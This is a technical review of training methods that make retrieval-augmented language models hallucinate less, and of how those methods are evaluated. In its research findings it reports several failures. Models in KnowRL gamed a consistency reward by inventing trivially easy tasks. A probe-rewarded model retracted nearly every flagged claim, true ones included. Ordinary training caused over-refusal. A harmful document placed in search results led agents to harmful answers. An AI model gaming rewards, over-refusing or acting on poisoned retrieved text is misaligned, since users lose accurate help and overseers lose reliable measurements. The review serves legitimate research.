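P_gen is the prediction with the adapter, and P_ret is the prediction of the frozen base model, without the adapter, for the same question and documents. This is the reverse KL from the previous section. The last term compares two answers with the reference:

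L_contrast = KL(P⁺ ‖ P_ret) − KL(P⁻ ‖ P_ret)

P⁺ is the model's predictions for a good answer, which the classifier scored below 0.3, and P⁻ is its predictions for a bad one, scored above 0.7. The bad answer comes from an earlier version of the model or from deliberately corrupting a good answer. Lowering this term moves P⁺ towards the reference and P⁻ away from it. The current adapter must compute both, because predictions stored from an earlier version are constants and provide no gradient.

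The weak point is the reference, which the paper treats as grounded. The same model produces it from the same documents, so it can contain the same error. Suppose that Mistral, with the museum page in its prompt, gives 1962 a probability of 0.6 and 1968 a probability of 0.4. An adapter normally starts with BA at zero, so P_gen equals P_ret, and L_KL is 0 and has no effect. If the supervised term then raises the probability of 1968 to 0.8, L_KL rises to 0.33 and works against the correction by pulling the model back towards predictions that favour 1962.

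Such a term can still be useful because, like the self-distillation penalty that Kaplan and colleagues used, it discourages the adapter from changing more than necessary. But the correction has to come from the supervised targets or from the good and bad answers the classifier selects.

### The reported gains

Dwivedi and Mishra report results on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. ROUGE-L measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and KL drift measures the distance from P_ret.

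| System | Answers flagged by the classifier | KL drift | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 35.4% | 0.78 | 37.5 |
| RAG with a plainly trained adapter | 26.1% | 0.61 | 56.9 |
| AutoRAG-LoRA | 18.9% | 0.42 | 64.8 |
| AutoRAG-LoRA without the KL term | 27.8% | 0.59 | 60.2 |
| AutoRAG-LoRA without prompt rewriting | 31.2% | 0.63 | 58.4 |

Without prompt rewriting, the full training procedure beats ordinary RAG by only 4.2 points, a quarter of the total gain. Rewriting changes the question, not the model's weights, so much of the improvement may not come from learning from detected errors. Testing rewriting without training would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

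Each test set has only 100 to 200 questions. Even with 200, the 7.2-point difference between AutoRAG-LoRA and the plain adapter is within the margin of error of about 8 points, so the benefit of the detector and the special losses over ordinary adapter training is uncertain. The drop from 35.4% to 18.9% is too large to be chance. No set of 100 to 200 questions can give all three reported figures (35.4%, 26.1% and 18.9%) as simple proportions, so they may be averages over several runs or sets.

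The table's KL drift for ordinary RAG is also odd, at 0.78, the highest of all. It should be close to zero unless rewriting the prompt makes an enormous difference, because ordinary RAG is the frozen base model reading retrieved documents, which is nearly the definition of the reference.

The study uses TruthfulQA for too many purposes. Dwivedi and Mishra tuned the weights 0.4 and 0.6 on it, took some of the classifier's training data from it, and reported their results on it. They do not say whether the adapter's training questions were separate from the test questions. TruthfulQA also tests for misconceptions, which makes it a poor guide to confabulation about obscure facts.

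One comparison does not depend on the classifier. The paper labels it human preference, but GPT-4 did the judging, and it preferred AutoRAG-LoRA's answers to the base model's on 54.5% of 200 questions. If there were no ties, this is within the margin of error of an even split. The reference list also credits Self-RAG, a well-known method by Asai and colleagues, to two different sets of authors, both wrong, and this carelessness adds to the doubt.

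### When the trigger grades the result

The most serious problem is that the same classifier triggers the training, sorts answers into good and bad, and determines the "hallucination rate", which is the share of answers it flags. Training an adapter can therefore lower this rate either by reducing unsupported claims or by producing unsupported claims that the classifier does not flag.

The real error rates of this classifier are unknown, but those of Obeso and colleagues' labelling procedure (80.6% detection, 15.8% false alarms) can illustrate the difference. At those rates, the 35.4% of answers flagged before training would mean that about 30% were wrong. If the classifier stayed equally good, the 18.9% flagged after training would mean that only about 5% were wrong. But it would also flag 18.9% if 30% were still wrong and its detection rate had fallen from 81% to 26%.

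Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so it can move the answers away from the examples the classifier was trained on. About 70% of those examples were synthetic, many of them made by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a "not". *Fast and Faithful* (2026) instead recommends training data that resembles the answers of the system in use, which it found benefits detectors most. In *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026), the detector LettuceDetect reached an AUC of 0.96 on the dataset it had trained on and 0.61 on the paper's own dataset. A fall that steep may be unlikely for this classifier, but some loss is plausible.

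### What an independent test would need

Whatever judges if an answer is supported has to be separate from the signal used in training. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, trained models on an internal signal but had GPT-4o-mini judge which answers the documents supported. They then repeated the evaluation with a judge from another model family. For one trained model, the two judges found 21.2% and 21.1% of answers unsupported, and for another, 27.7% and 24.1%. People would still have to check a sample, since two automatic judges can make the same mistakes.

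AutoRAG-LoRA would also need more questions, with separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. Detecting a difference like the one between 26.1% and 18.9% with 80% probability takes about 520 questions per system. One comparison system should use the same rewriting and retrieval without training. Another should train on randomly chosen answers, to show whether the detector's selection matters. The untrained model should also get a second attempt at flagged questions, because AutoRAG-LoRA's adapter switches on only after a first answer has failed.

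Finally, the test has to include both trustworthy and untrustworthy documents. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of each of 1,000 questions. One had no added text, and the others had a hint towards a wrong answer, a hint towards the right one, or irrelevant text. The hints looked like search snippets, lecture notes or answer keys. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from 2024, answered correctly before and after two kinds of preference training.

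| Added text | Before training | Trained on misleading text only | Trained on all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| Misleading | 54.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% |
| Correct | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.0% |
| Irrelevant | 69.3% | 70.6% | 71.6% |

The model trained on misleading text alone did much worse when the added text was right, even worse than with no text at all. The balanced training, which Sun and colleagues call SCOPE, gave the same resistance to misleading text without this damage. A test with only the first two versions would rate both kinds of training about equally. The damage was much smaller in Qwen3-4B, at 2.7 points, so its size depends on the model.

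In most entries in a log of corrections, by contrast, the page is right and the model's first answer is wrong, so training on them alone might teach the model to accept any page. The developer could add the same questions with misleading pages, as in the balanced training. However, Sun and colleagues built their training pairs from questions that the model answered correctly on its own. The Ellersby model can't answer these questions correctly on its own, so it could reject a wrong page only because of clues in the page itself, such as the name of a different county.

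### Correcting with a stronger model, and training with false documents

RAG-HAT, a 2024 method by Song and colleagues, also uses a detector, which finds unsupported claims in an answer and describes what is wrong with them. A stronger model uses these descriptions to rewrite the answer, so the model being trained learns from a better source than its own second reading. Preference training (DPO) then teaches it to favour the rewritten answer over the original. Jia and colleagues cite RAG-HAT as evidence that this kind of training can reduce hallucinations.

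The advantage of this design over AutoRAG-LoRA is that the preferred answer can differ from what the base model would have said. But errors the detector misses never become training pairs, and the rewriting may bring in the stronger model's style. In Lim and colleagues' image tests, LLaVA gained far less from GPT-4V's corrections than from corrections in its own words, though this may not hold for answers with the evidence in the prompt.

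*Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) presents a method that needs no detector. The researchers built 1,653 examples from legal documents, scientific papers, news and technical reports. Each contains a question, a passage that answers it, a fictitious passage that gives a plausible wrong answer, and a reference answer based only on the true passage. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, to give the reference answer with both passages in the prompt. For Ellersby, this would mean showing the model the museum page and an invented page that says 1971, and training it to answer 1968.

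The training took 20 steps, about one pass through the data. Accuracy on the held-out examples rose from 76.97% to 98.18%, or from 127 to 162 right answers out of about 165. This is a gain of 21.2 percentage points, which Lee and colleagues report as 21.2%. In a variant that marked the boundaries of the passages with tags, accuracy rose from 78.79% to 96.97%. Lee and colleagues suggest that unstructured prompts lead to better learning, but the two variants ended only two right answers apart.

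This accuracy score measures grounding. The judge, GPT-4o, is given the true passage and marks an answer as inaccurate if it contains details that are not in the passage. An incomplete answer counts as accurate as long as it adds nothing. The model does not seem to have raised its accuracy score by saying less, because its scores for helpfulness and depth also rose. But GPT-4o also wrote the fictitious passages and the reference answers, so it may favour answers that resemble its own.

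GPT-4o wrote all the false passages, while the true ones come from real documents, so the model could have learned to distrust text that reads like GPT-4o's. That shortcut would work in this test but fail on a real page about the wrong village. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that generated text may differ from real retrieval errors. They could test for the shortcut by having GPT-4o reword the true passages, or by taking the false ones from real documents. Every example also contains exactly one true and one false passage, so the model never encounters a search in which every page is wrong.

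### Adding an internal signal to the training

Unlike AutoRAG-LoRA's trigger, RAGognizer uses a signal from inside the model being trained. It attaches a small classifier, called a detection head, to one of the model's middle layers. For each token of an answer, the head estimates the probability p that the token belongs to a claim the documents do not support. Training minimises

L = L_CE + λ × L_detect

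where L_detect adds up −ln p for the unsupported tokens and −ln(1 − p) for the others, and λ is 1. An ordinary probe leaves the model as it is. Here, the detection loss also changes the model's LoRA adapter, so that the activations for supported and unsupported claims become easier to tell apart.

Ridder and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia whose sources were dated after 23 May 2024. The four models that supplied the training answers could not have seen these sources, so, as with Ellersby, they had nothing reliable to recall. About half of the 4,623 prompts include documents that contain the answer, and the rest include documents that are only similar. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported parts of the models' answers.

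The table compares the older Llama-2-7B before training, after ordinary LoRA training on reference answers, and after training with the detection head. The refusal rates are calculated from the accuracy and overall refusal rates in the paper.

| Llama-2-7B | Before training | Reference answers only | With the detection head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, answer in the documents | 43.0% | 60.9% | 15.5% |
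| Hallucinated, answer missing | 70.9% | 26.8% | 11.1% |
| Refused, answer in the documents | 10% | 58% | 4% |
| Refused, answer missing | 36% | 75% | 87% |

When the documents held the answer, the main effect of ordinary training was that the model refused far too often, answering only 42% of these questions. Its hallucination rate of 60.9% suggests that training also made hallucination worse, but at least 19 of those points must come from refusals labelled as hallucinations, perhaps because they falsely claimed that the documents lacked the answer. A developer who trains on the log with the pages in the prompt could also end up with a model that refuses too often.

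The model with the detection head refused mostly when it should. It is unclear how much the head contributed to this, because this model and the comparison model probably differed in their training texts as well as their losses. The head needs training answers that contain hallucinations, while the comparison model learned from clean reference answers. In the newer Qwen3-4B, training with the head lowered the share of answers with hallucinations from an already low 5.6% to 3.6%. Ridder and colleagues did not run the ordinary training on this model, so it is unknown whether training with the head has any advantage over it there.

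## Training the model to search or abstain when it does not know

The developer can also use the Ellersby entry to train the model to search or abstain when it lacks the answer. The model sees the question without the museum page, and the training target is a search request instead of the year, or "I don't know" if the model has no search tool. The supervised loss is the same as before. The trained model starts searches itself, so the system no longer needs a separate threshold to trigger them.

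### Relabelling the log

The simplest rule is to label every logged episode "search", because the trigger fired. A better rule compares the model's own answers with the corrected one and applies that label only if fewer than half match. The table applies both rules to the logged Ellersby episode and to two variations on it.

| Episode | Model's five answers | Answer after the search | Target if the trigger decides | Target if the answers decide |
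|---|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 1962, 1958, 1971, 1962, 1949 | 1968 | Search | Search |
| False alarm | 1968, 1968, 1962, 1968, 1971 | 1968 | Search | "1968" |
| Missed confabulation | 1962 five times | No search | "1962" | Unknown until someone checks |

In the earlier illustration with 10,000 answers, 198 of the 1,318 log entries were false alarms, so the first rule would mislabel 15% of the log. The second rule would mislabel at most 10%, and probably much less, because its only errors would be the 20 right answers that the search made wrong and any of the 112 uncorrected confabulations where the search returned the model's own error.

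A wrong correction often does no harm when the model is being trained to search. If the museum page is mistaken and the station closed in 1969, the model's answer of 1962 is still wrong, so "search" is still the right label. Training the model to recall the page's date would teach it a false year.

The developer also needs examples whose target is a direct answer, or the model could lower its loss by searching every time. The false alarms supply a few. The rest have to come from answers that triggered no search, and some of those are confabulations that went undetected. The developer can also use searches that found nothing useful to teach the model to abstain after a failed search, by showing it the unhelpful documents with "I don't know" as the target.

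### Self-RAG: search requests as part of the text

An early method, *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023), added special tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary so that the model could indicate, as it wrote, whether to retrieve documents. Other added tokens indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model has just written, and how useful the answer is on a scale from 1 to 5.

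To create the training data, GPT-4 labelled between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of token. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama-2-7B, called the critic, to imitate these labels, and it agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time on most kinds of token. The critic inserted tokens into 150,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and a search system added passages wherever the tokens called for them. The researchers trained the main model on this text with ordinary next-word prediction, but left the retrieved passages out of the loss so that the model learned to request and use passages rather than write them.

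Asked about Ellersby, such a model would produce the retrieval token, and the system would fetch several passages. The model would write a candidate sentence from each passage and score it by

score = p(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Each of the last three terms is based on the probability that the model assigns to the best rating. The developer can also have the model search whenever the probability of the retrieval token exceeds a threshold, which was 0.2 for most tasks. Raising the threshold reduces the number of searches without new training, but it lowered accuracy more on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, than on health claims.

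The 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG answered 54.9% of PopQA questions correctly. Llama 2 reached 48.7% after fine-tuning on the same instruction-output pairs without reflection tokens or retrieved passages, with documents supplied only at test time. But Self-RAG also learned to read passages and to choose between candidate sentences, so the 6.2-point gain is weak evidence that learning when to search improves accuracy.

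GPT-4's labels also had little to do with what Llama 2 knew. GPT-4 judged whether web documents would help produce a better response, so a question would get the same label whichever model was being trained. A model can learn from such labels that questions about local dates usually call for documents and requests for personal essays do not, but it cannot learn which local dates it already knows.

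### Turning the model's knowledge into preferences

In *Learning to Trust Your Feelings*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) made the labels specific to each model. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, starts with about 7,000 English and 7,000 Chinese question–answer pairs that GPT-3.5 wrote from Wikipedia passages. The model answers each question several times and, when asked, also writes a reply that expresses uncertainty.

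An automatic tool then scores every answer by adding four measures: its similarity to the model's other answers, its word overlap with the reference answer, its similarity in meaning to that reference, and a probe's estimate of whether the model knows the subject. Answers that score above the median count as right. If all the answers to a question are right, the tool marks the question as known, and if all are wrong, as unknown. These labels determine the preferences:

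| Question | Preferred order |
|---|---|
| Known | Best answer, then uncertainty |
| Mixed | Best answer, then uncertainty, then worst answer |
| Unknown | Uncertainty, then worst answer |

For Ellersby, "I'm not sure" would rank above a year such as 1949, and 1968 would not appear in the ranking because the model never produced it. Liang and colleagues trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train the language model by reinforcement learning.

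The gains were modest. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-chat-14B improved from 43.7% to 49.1%, while Llama-2-chat-13B fell from 21.5% to 20.9%. The five models' average scores on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by 0.5 to 3.2 points. Liang and colleagues do not report how often the trained models abstained when they did not know the answer, or how often they refused questions they could have answered.

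Using the median as the cut-off is a weakness because it counts half of the answers as wrong however much the model knows. As a result, the tool marked between 45% and 52% of questions as known for each of the five models. A model that knew nearly everything would still learn to express doubt about its less consistent answers. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 81% of them. A log of corrections allows a better cut-off, because the developer can count how many of the model's answers match the corrected one.

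### KnowRL: rewarding agreement

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, removed reference answers altogether. The model invents tasks that it judges feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight more times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority:

r = (number of judgements in the majority) / 8

Six judgements of "feasible" and two of "infeasible" give a reward of 0.75. The reinforcement learning runs for up to 30 rounds. During training, the models began to generate trivially easy or needlessly complicated tasks on which the judgements were certain to agree, so Kale and Dhami added filters to remove those tasks.

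They report gains of up to 28% and 12%, but these are relative. Llama-3.1-8B's consistency in judging its own tasks rose from 33.6% to 43.0%, or 9.4 points. On SelfAware, an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, its F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The test used 500 questions of each type. If the F1 score was calculated for one type, as it usually is, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7. That is higher than the trained Llama model's score and only slightly lower than the trained Qwen-2.5-7B's 68.3.

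KnowRL's reward also does not depend on whether the model's judgements are correct. A model that judges the Ellersby question answerable eight times out of eight earns the full reward, although it would get the year wrong. KnowRL can make a model more consistent about its limits, but confident confabulations are also consistent. The method involves no search, so training would not reveal the mistake.

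### Search agents that learn when to search

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train models that can call a search engine while they reason. Search-R1, an influential example, rewards the model with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which gives it no reason to skip a search. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the official Search-R1 model searched for every question in their tests, including the 27.6% that it could answer from memory. This contradicts *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), which credits Search-R1 with teaching models to search only when necessary.

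One remedy is to give a correct answer less reward the more the model searches. In the simplest version that Lin and colleagues tested, a correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 per search and a wrong answer earns 0. IKEA, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, gives correct answers a bonus that shrinks with each search. It also gives a wrong answer a small reward if the model searched.

AdaSearch instead trains the model separately to answer questions and to decide whether to search. In the first stage, the model answers each question both from memory and with the search engine, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The researchers then have it answer the training questions from memory several times. They label a question "can answer" if at least half of its answers are right, and "cannot answer" otherwise. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether its knowledge is sufficient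 and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label. In use, the model gives this verdict first, then either answers from memory or searches up to three times.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The accuracy and error figures are averages over seven datasets, and the search counts are averages over all questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Wrong among answers given without a search | Needless searches among questions it could answer | Searches per question |
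|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a search engine | 23.1% | 77% | – | 0 |
| Search-R1 | 38.1% | – | 100% | 1.64 |
| Fixed cost per search | 33.2% | 64% | 23% | 0.77 |
| IKEA | 35.3% | 55% | 41% or 47% | 0.88 |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 55% | 31% | 1.08 |

(IKEA has two values because the paper gives two recall figures.) AdaSearch made a third fewer searches than Search-R1 and was 2.1 points less accurate. More than half of the answers it gave without searching were wrong. Searching would not have corrected all of them, because even Search-R1, which searched more, got most questions wrong.

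The fixed penalty per search made the model search too little. The penalty is small, so searching for obscure facts still earns a higher expected reward. If the model has a 5% chance of being right from memory and a 90% chance after one search, its expected reward is 0.05 without searching and 0.855 with one search. The model seems to have learned a general habit of avoiding searches instead. On a set of questions whose answers nobody knows, it searched 43% of the time, against 100% for AdaSearch. The best final response to such questions would be "I don't know", but AdaSearch does not train the model to give it.

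Lin and colleagues conclude that AdaSearch makes better search decisions than methods that penalize searches. Its decisions have the highest F1 score, 54.0 against 47.7 for IKEA. But it has no advantage over IKEA in accuracy for a given number of searches. Sending a random 74% of questions to IKEA and the rest to Search-R1 would give about the same result as AdaSearch, 36.0% accuracy with 1.08 searches per question. This comparison is rough because the paper averages accuracy and searches differently.

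The most relevant result for a developer with a log comes from a variant that used supervised fine-tuning on the labels instead of reinforcement learning in the second stage. On Qwen2.5-3B, it did about as well as the full method, with 37.0% accuracy and an F1 of 51.1. On Llama-3.2-3B, it did worse, with 36.6% accuracy and an F1 of 55.6, compared with 39.0% and 60.6 for the full method. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore teach the decision, though the reasoning before the verdict seems to help on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

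*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes two other agents. FrugalRAG first learns to search widely and then when to stop. SSRL trains by searching its own memory before it gets a real search engine.

### Retracting an answer already written

A model that starts to answer without searching may still be able to withdraw a mistake. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested this with questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept only wrong answers that the model could recognise as wrong. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton but, when asked separately where she was born, give another city. They then placed each wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

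Llama-3.1-8B retracted 25% of these wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B 11% and OLMo-2-7B 13%. On a second set of questions, which named a parent and asked for the celebrity child, the rates were between 1.5% and 15%.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained probes on other question sets to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When they applied the probes to these replies, wrong answers that the model let stand scored high, like right ones, and answers it retracted scored low. The model could give the correct birthplace when asked for it, but while it answered the original question, its activations resembled those for a true answer. These activations influence retraction as well as predicting it. When Yang and Jia shifted them towards "false" at the last token of the answer, the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, and a shift towards "true" almost eliminated retractions.

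Part of the effect is that a model confident in its answer stops after giving it. On the first question set, Llama-3.1-8B ended its reply immediately after the answer in 74% of cases. Adding the word "is" after the answer forced it to continue and raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from about 26% to 57%. The same change did not help on the celebrity questions.

Yang and Jia then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to continue wrong answers with "is not the correct answer" and right ones with "is the correct answer". After training, the model retracted 85% of its wrong answers on the first set and 90% on the second. On the first set, 78% of its retractions were justified, down from 90% before training. The gains were smaller on kinds of questions that the training had not covered.

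A developer could build the same training examples from the log by pairing the Ellersby question and "1962" with a retraction. But the log contains far more wrong first answers than right ones, so the developer would have to add right answers or the model might learn to retract everything. Llama-3.1-8B came close to doing this after the shift towards "false". It retracted 93% of wrong answers on the first set, but about half of the answers it retracted were right. Training might also help the Ellersby model less, because it lacks the separate knowledge that made these mistakes recognisable.

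### What wrong labels teach

If the log contains a false alarm, the model learns to search for something it knows when the target is "search", or to refuse when the target is "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) examines a common form of refusal training, which replaces the target with "I don't know" wherever the model's original answer was wrong. It reports that after such training, accuracy fell by more than a third of its previous level on both datasets, from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions.

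Zhu and colleagues trace part of this loss to similar questions with opposite labels. Suppose a model can correctly say when the lifeboat station in one village closed, but not the one in the next. The model's activations for the two questions are almost identical, but the training target is a year for one and a refusal for the other. The model may then refuse both. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs by comparing activations. To reduce the problem, they keep only the known questions that the model answers most consistently and the unknown ones that it answers least consistently.

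This reduces the conflict, but it also removes confident errors from the refusal examples. A model that always wrongly answers 1962 would never learn to abstain on that question from this training.

One of Lin and colleagues' tests is close to a controlled experiment with wrong labels. They varied the share of right answers the model had to give for a question to be labelled "can answer". At a threshold of 0.9, even questions that the model gets right four times out of five are labelled "cannot answer", which resembles filling the log with false alarms. At 0.1, many questions that it usually gets wrong are labelled "can answer", which resembles including missed confabulations.

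| Share of right answers required | Correct answers | Wrong among answers given without a search | Needless searches among questions it could answer | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.8% | 56% | 31% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 36.0% | 55% | 31% | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 36.8% | 44% | 59% | 1.21 |

The strict labels nearly doubled the rate of needless searches. They also improved accuracy slightly, so a developer who cares more about avoiding errors than about limiting searches may accept some needless ones. The loose labels changed little, perhaps because few questions had a success rate between 0.1 and 0.5. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more uniform, so the model gets most questions right either nearly always or almost never.

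That result gives little reassurance about a real log, where the missed confabulations include answers that are wrong every time. Lin and colleagues could still label these correctly with a threshold of 0.1 because they had reference answers. Without reference answers, they would be labeled "can answer", and the model would be rewarded for repeating them without a search.

Needless searches also make a model less safe. Lin and colleagues placed a harmful document at the top of the first search results and measured how often it led the model to give a harmful answer. The rate was 91.7% for Search-R1 and 76.7% for AdaSearch, which retrieved the document less often because it searched less often.

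### Labels that expire

A label such as "cannot answer" describes the model at the time of labelling. If the developer also uses the Ellersby entry to teach the model the year, the model may soon answer 1968 reliably while the old label still trains it to search. R1-Searcher++, another agent in the 2025 survey of deep research systems, deliberately creates this situation. It rewrites retrieved facts as examples of answering from memory, so that the model needs fewer searches later.

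A "can answer" label would also become false if the model later forgot the answer. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, learning new facts made a model forget some old ones.

Training can change which questions a model answers correctly even when it isn't meant to teach new facts. In Lin and colleagues' tests, practice at answering from memory raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy without searching from 22.0% to 29.6%, although some of this gain may come from learning the answer format. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave to the right option then rose on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where it had been below 0.5. Any rise counts, even one from 0.20 to 0.21, so 69% is not the share of "I don't know" labels that became false. To avoid teaching the model to say "I don't know" to questions it has learned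 to answer, they do this fine-tuning as a trial run before the main training and drop every "I don't know" example on which the model improved.

It is less clear how much stale labels harm search decisions. Lin and colleagues tested a method that rewarded decisions according to labels made before training. On Qwen2.5-3B, it reached an F1 of 51.3, compared with 54.0 for AdaSearch, which makes its labels after the first stage. They suspect stale labels caused the gap, but a version of AdaSearch that made new labels at every training step also scored 51.3, so up-to-date labels alone do not explain the difference. On Llama-3.2-3B, the version with new labels at every step scored 58.6, compared with 55.8 for the method with labels made before training.

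Relabelling means asking the current model the same questions again, without documents, and comparing its answers with the stored corrections. At ten answers per question, the model would have to generate 13,180 short answers for the 1,318 entries in the illustration. Zhu and colleagues' procedure doubles this number because it tests the model before and after the rehearsal, which also requires computation.

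Sampling fewer answers per question makes the labels noisier. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, using a single answer would wrongly label the question "can answer" 20% of the time, compared with 3% for ten answers. The practical loss may be small, since AdaSearch still reached 35.1% accuracy and an F1 of 52.1 with one answer per question.

Questions that triggered no search take more work to relabel, because the log contains no correction to compare the answers with. The developer would have to run a search for each one, or for a sample of them.

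Facts that change also need a new search. If the logged answer about the British prime minister predates the change of office in July 2026, a model that still names Keir Starmer would match it, so relabelling against the log would confirm a "can answer" label that had become false. AdaSearch's tests could not reveal this problem because they used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

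## Using internal signals or retrieved evidence as a reward

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because it scores the answers that the current model writes. But the developer has to compute the score millions of times, so it must require little compute. The score can come from the model's activations or from retrieved documents, both of which the Ellersby loop already uses.

### Probes that grade the model's corrections

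In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to repair its own long answers. Their system uses four probes. One marks each checkable claim in an answer, such as a name, a date or a citation, and another estimates how likely the claim is to be false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, the model receives the claim in a separate prompt and must maintain, retract or correct it. The third probe grades retractions, and the fourth grades corrections.

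In an answer about Grace Kelly, for example, the model wrote that she staged plays at a family estate called Kylemore Manor. Without searching, it then wrote a correction stating that there was no such estate and that she had trained at the American Academy of Dramatic Arts.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had used web search earlier, to label the data for training the probes. It checked about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and found 23% of them false. The untrained Gemma then tried to correct or retract the false claims, and Gemini searched again to grade some 660,000 of these attempts. Only 15% of the corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions, which only require identifying the error and withdrawing it.

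Because retractions are so much easier, a model rewarded equally for both would soon do nothing else. The reward therefore favours corrections:

reward for a correction = p

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × (p − λ)

Here p is the relevant probe's estimate of the probability of success. The researchers keep both p and the bracketed term in the second formula between 0.1 and 0.95. After each step they add 0.2 × (share of repairs that are retractions − 0.4) to λ, so λ grows whenever that share exceeds 40%. Unreadable repairs receive a reward of −0.2, and vague ones receive 0.

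With λ at 0.2 and p at 0.9, a correction receives a reward of 0.90 and a retraction 0.46. If the model lacks the right fact, its correction might have a p of only 0.1, and a retraction then gets the higher reward. The model can thus learn to correct claims when it has the right fact and retract the rest. The published rules give no reward for maintaining a claim, even a true one.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

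Prasad and colleagues report that the full system reduces hallucinations by 58% on 999 test questions. The table splits this reduction into three parts and compares the full system with simpler versions. All figures are percentages of the original number of false claims.

| System | Changed weights | Corrections left in the text | Direct repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with monitoring | 0 | 25.9 | 5.0 | 30.9 |
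| Trained model, corrections kept out of the text | 10.0 | 0 | 21.3 | 31.4 |
| Trained model, corrections left in the text | 10.0 | 34.7 | 11.8 | 56.6 |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 repairs | 10.0 | 35.4 | 12.5 | 58.0 |

The original model made about 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model makes 15.8 without the probes, and this reduction is the 10-point gain from the changed weights. When the system inserts each repair into the answer before the model continues, the number falls to 9.6. The model no longer builds on the repaired errors, and it may also become more careful in general. The repairs resolve about 3.1 of the remaining false claims but damage 0.9 true ones, which leaves 7.4.

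More than half of the 58% doesn't require any training, because the untrained model with the same monitoring already reaches 30.9%, mostly because its repairs, though poor, stay in the text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own article about the paper, puts the contribution of those retained repairs at 24.9 points instead of 25.9. Training adds about 26 points when the monitoring stays on, but only the 10 points when the model answers without probes.

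Those 10 points are still relevant to whether training on detected errors also reduces undetected ones. The probes detected 10.9 of the original model's false claims per answer and missed 6.6. After training, they detected 9.6 and missed 6.2. Detected errors fell by 12% and missed errors by 6%. Missed errors fell in all three runs, so the training did reduce them, but the effect was small.

Gemini found 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. With repairs left in the text, the number fell to 59.1, but the number of claims that Gemini did not judge false rose from about 46 to 49.5. Some of these claims may be statements in the repairs.

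When the text includes repairs, the monitoring has a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, the rates assumed in the earlier illustration with 10,000 answers. Of the false claims the monitoring detects, the trained model corrects 22%, properly retracts 36% and handles 42% badly, so only about a third of all the false claims it still makes are resolved. Readers still see even these claims, because the system adds the repair after the error instead of replacing it.

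### What the model learned

The appendix contains results from several points during training. The table shows results without the repairs in the text, and each figure is an average of three runs.

| Training steps | Detected false claims corrected | Detected false claims properly retracted | True claims kept after a false alarm | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% | 37% | 17.5 |
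| 60 | 3% | 50% | 5% | 17.5 |
| 180 | 12% | 32% | 1% | 16.4 |
| 300 | 13% | 43% | 0% | 15.6 |
| 360 | 17% | 36% | 0% | 15.8 |

Within 60 steps, the model learned to retract almost anything the monitor flagged. It then resolved 53% of detected errors, about the same share as at the end of training, but its ordinary answers had not improved. Over the remaining steps, it learned to replace some retractions with corrections and made fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. This improvement may have come from learning to correct errors or from the longer training.

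The fourth column shows a serious side effect. The untrained model kept 37% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged, while the trained model kept almost none, because the reward gives no credit for keeping a claim. In the Ellersby system, a false alarm instead starts a search, which usually confirms the right answer.

Bad repairs can also introduce new errors. After withdrawing an invented memoir by the comedian Marc Maron, the model wrote that he had never published a book, although he has published several. It also denied the existence of *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real and important US Supreme Court case, when only some details about the parties were invented. In about 3% of answers, a wrong repair disrupted the rest of the text. In one, the model wrote that it had never heard of the case the user had asked about, then repeatedly discussed the case and retracted what it had written.

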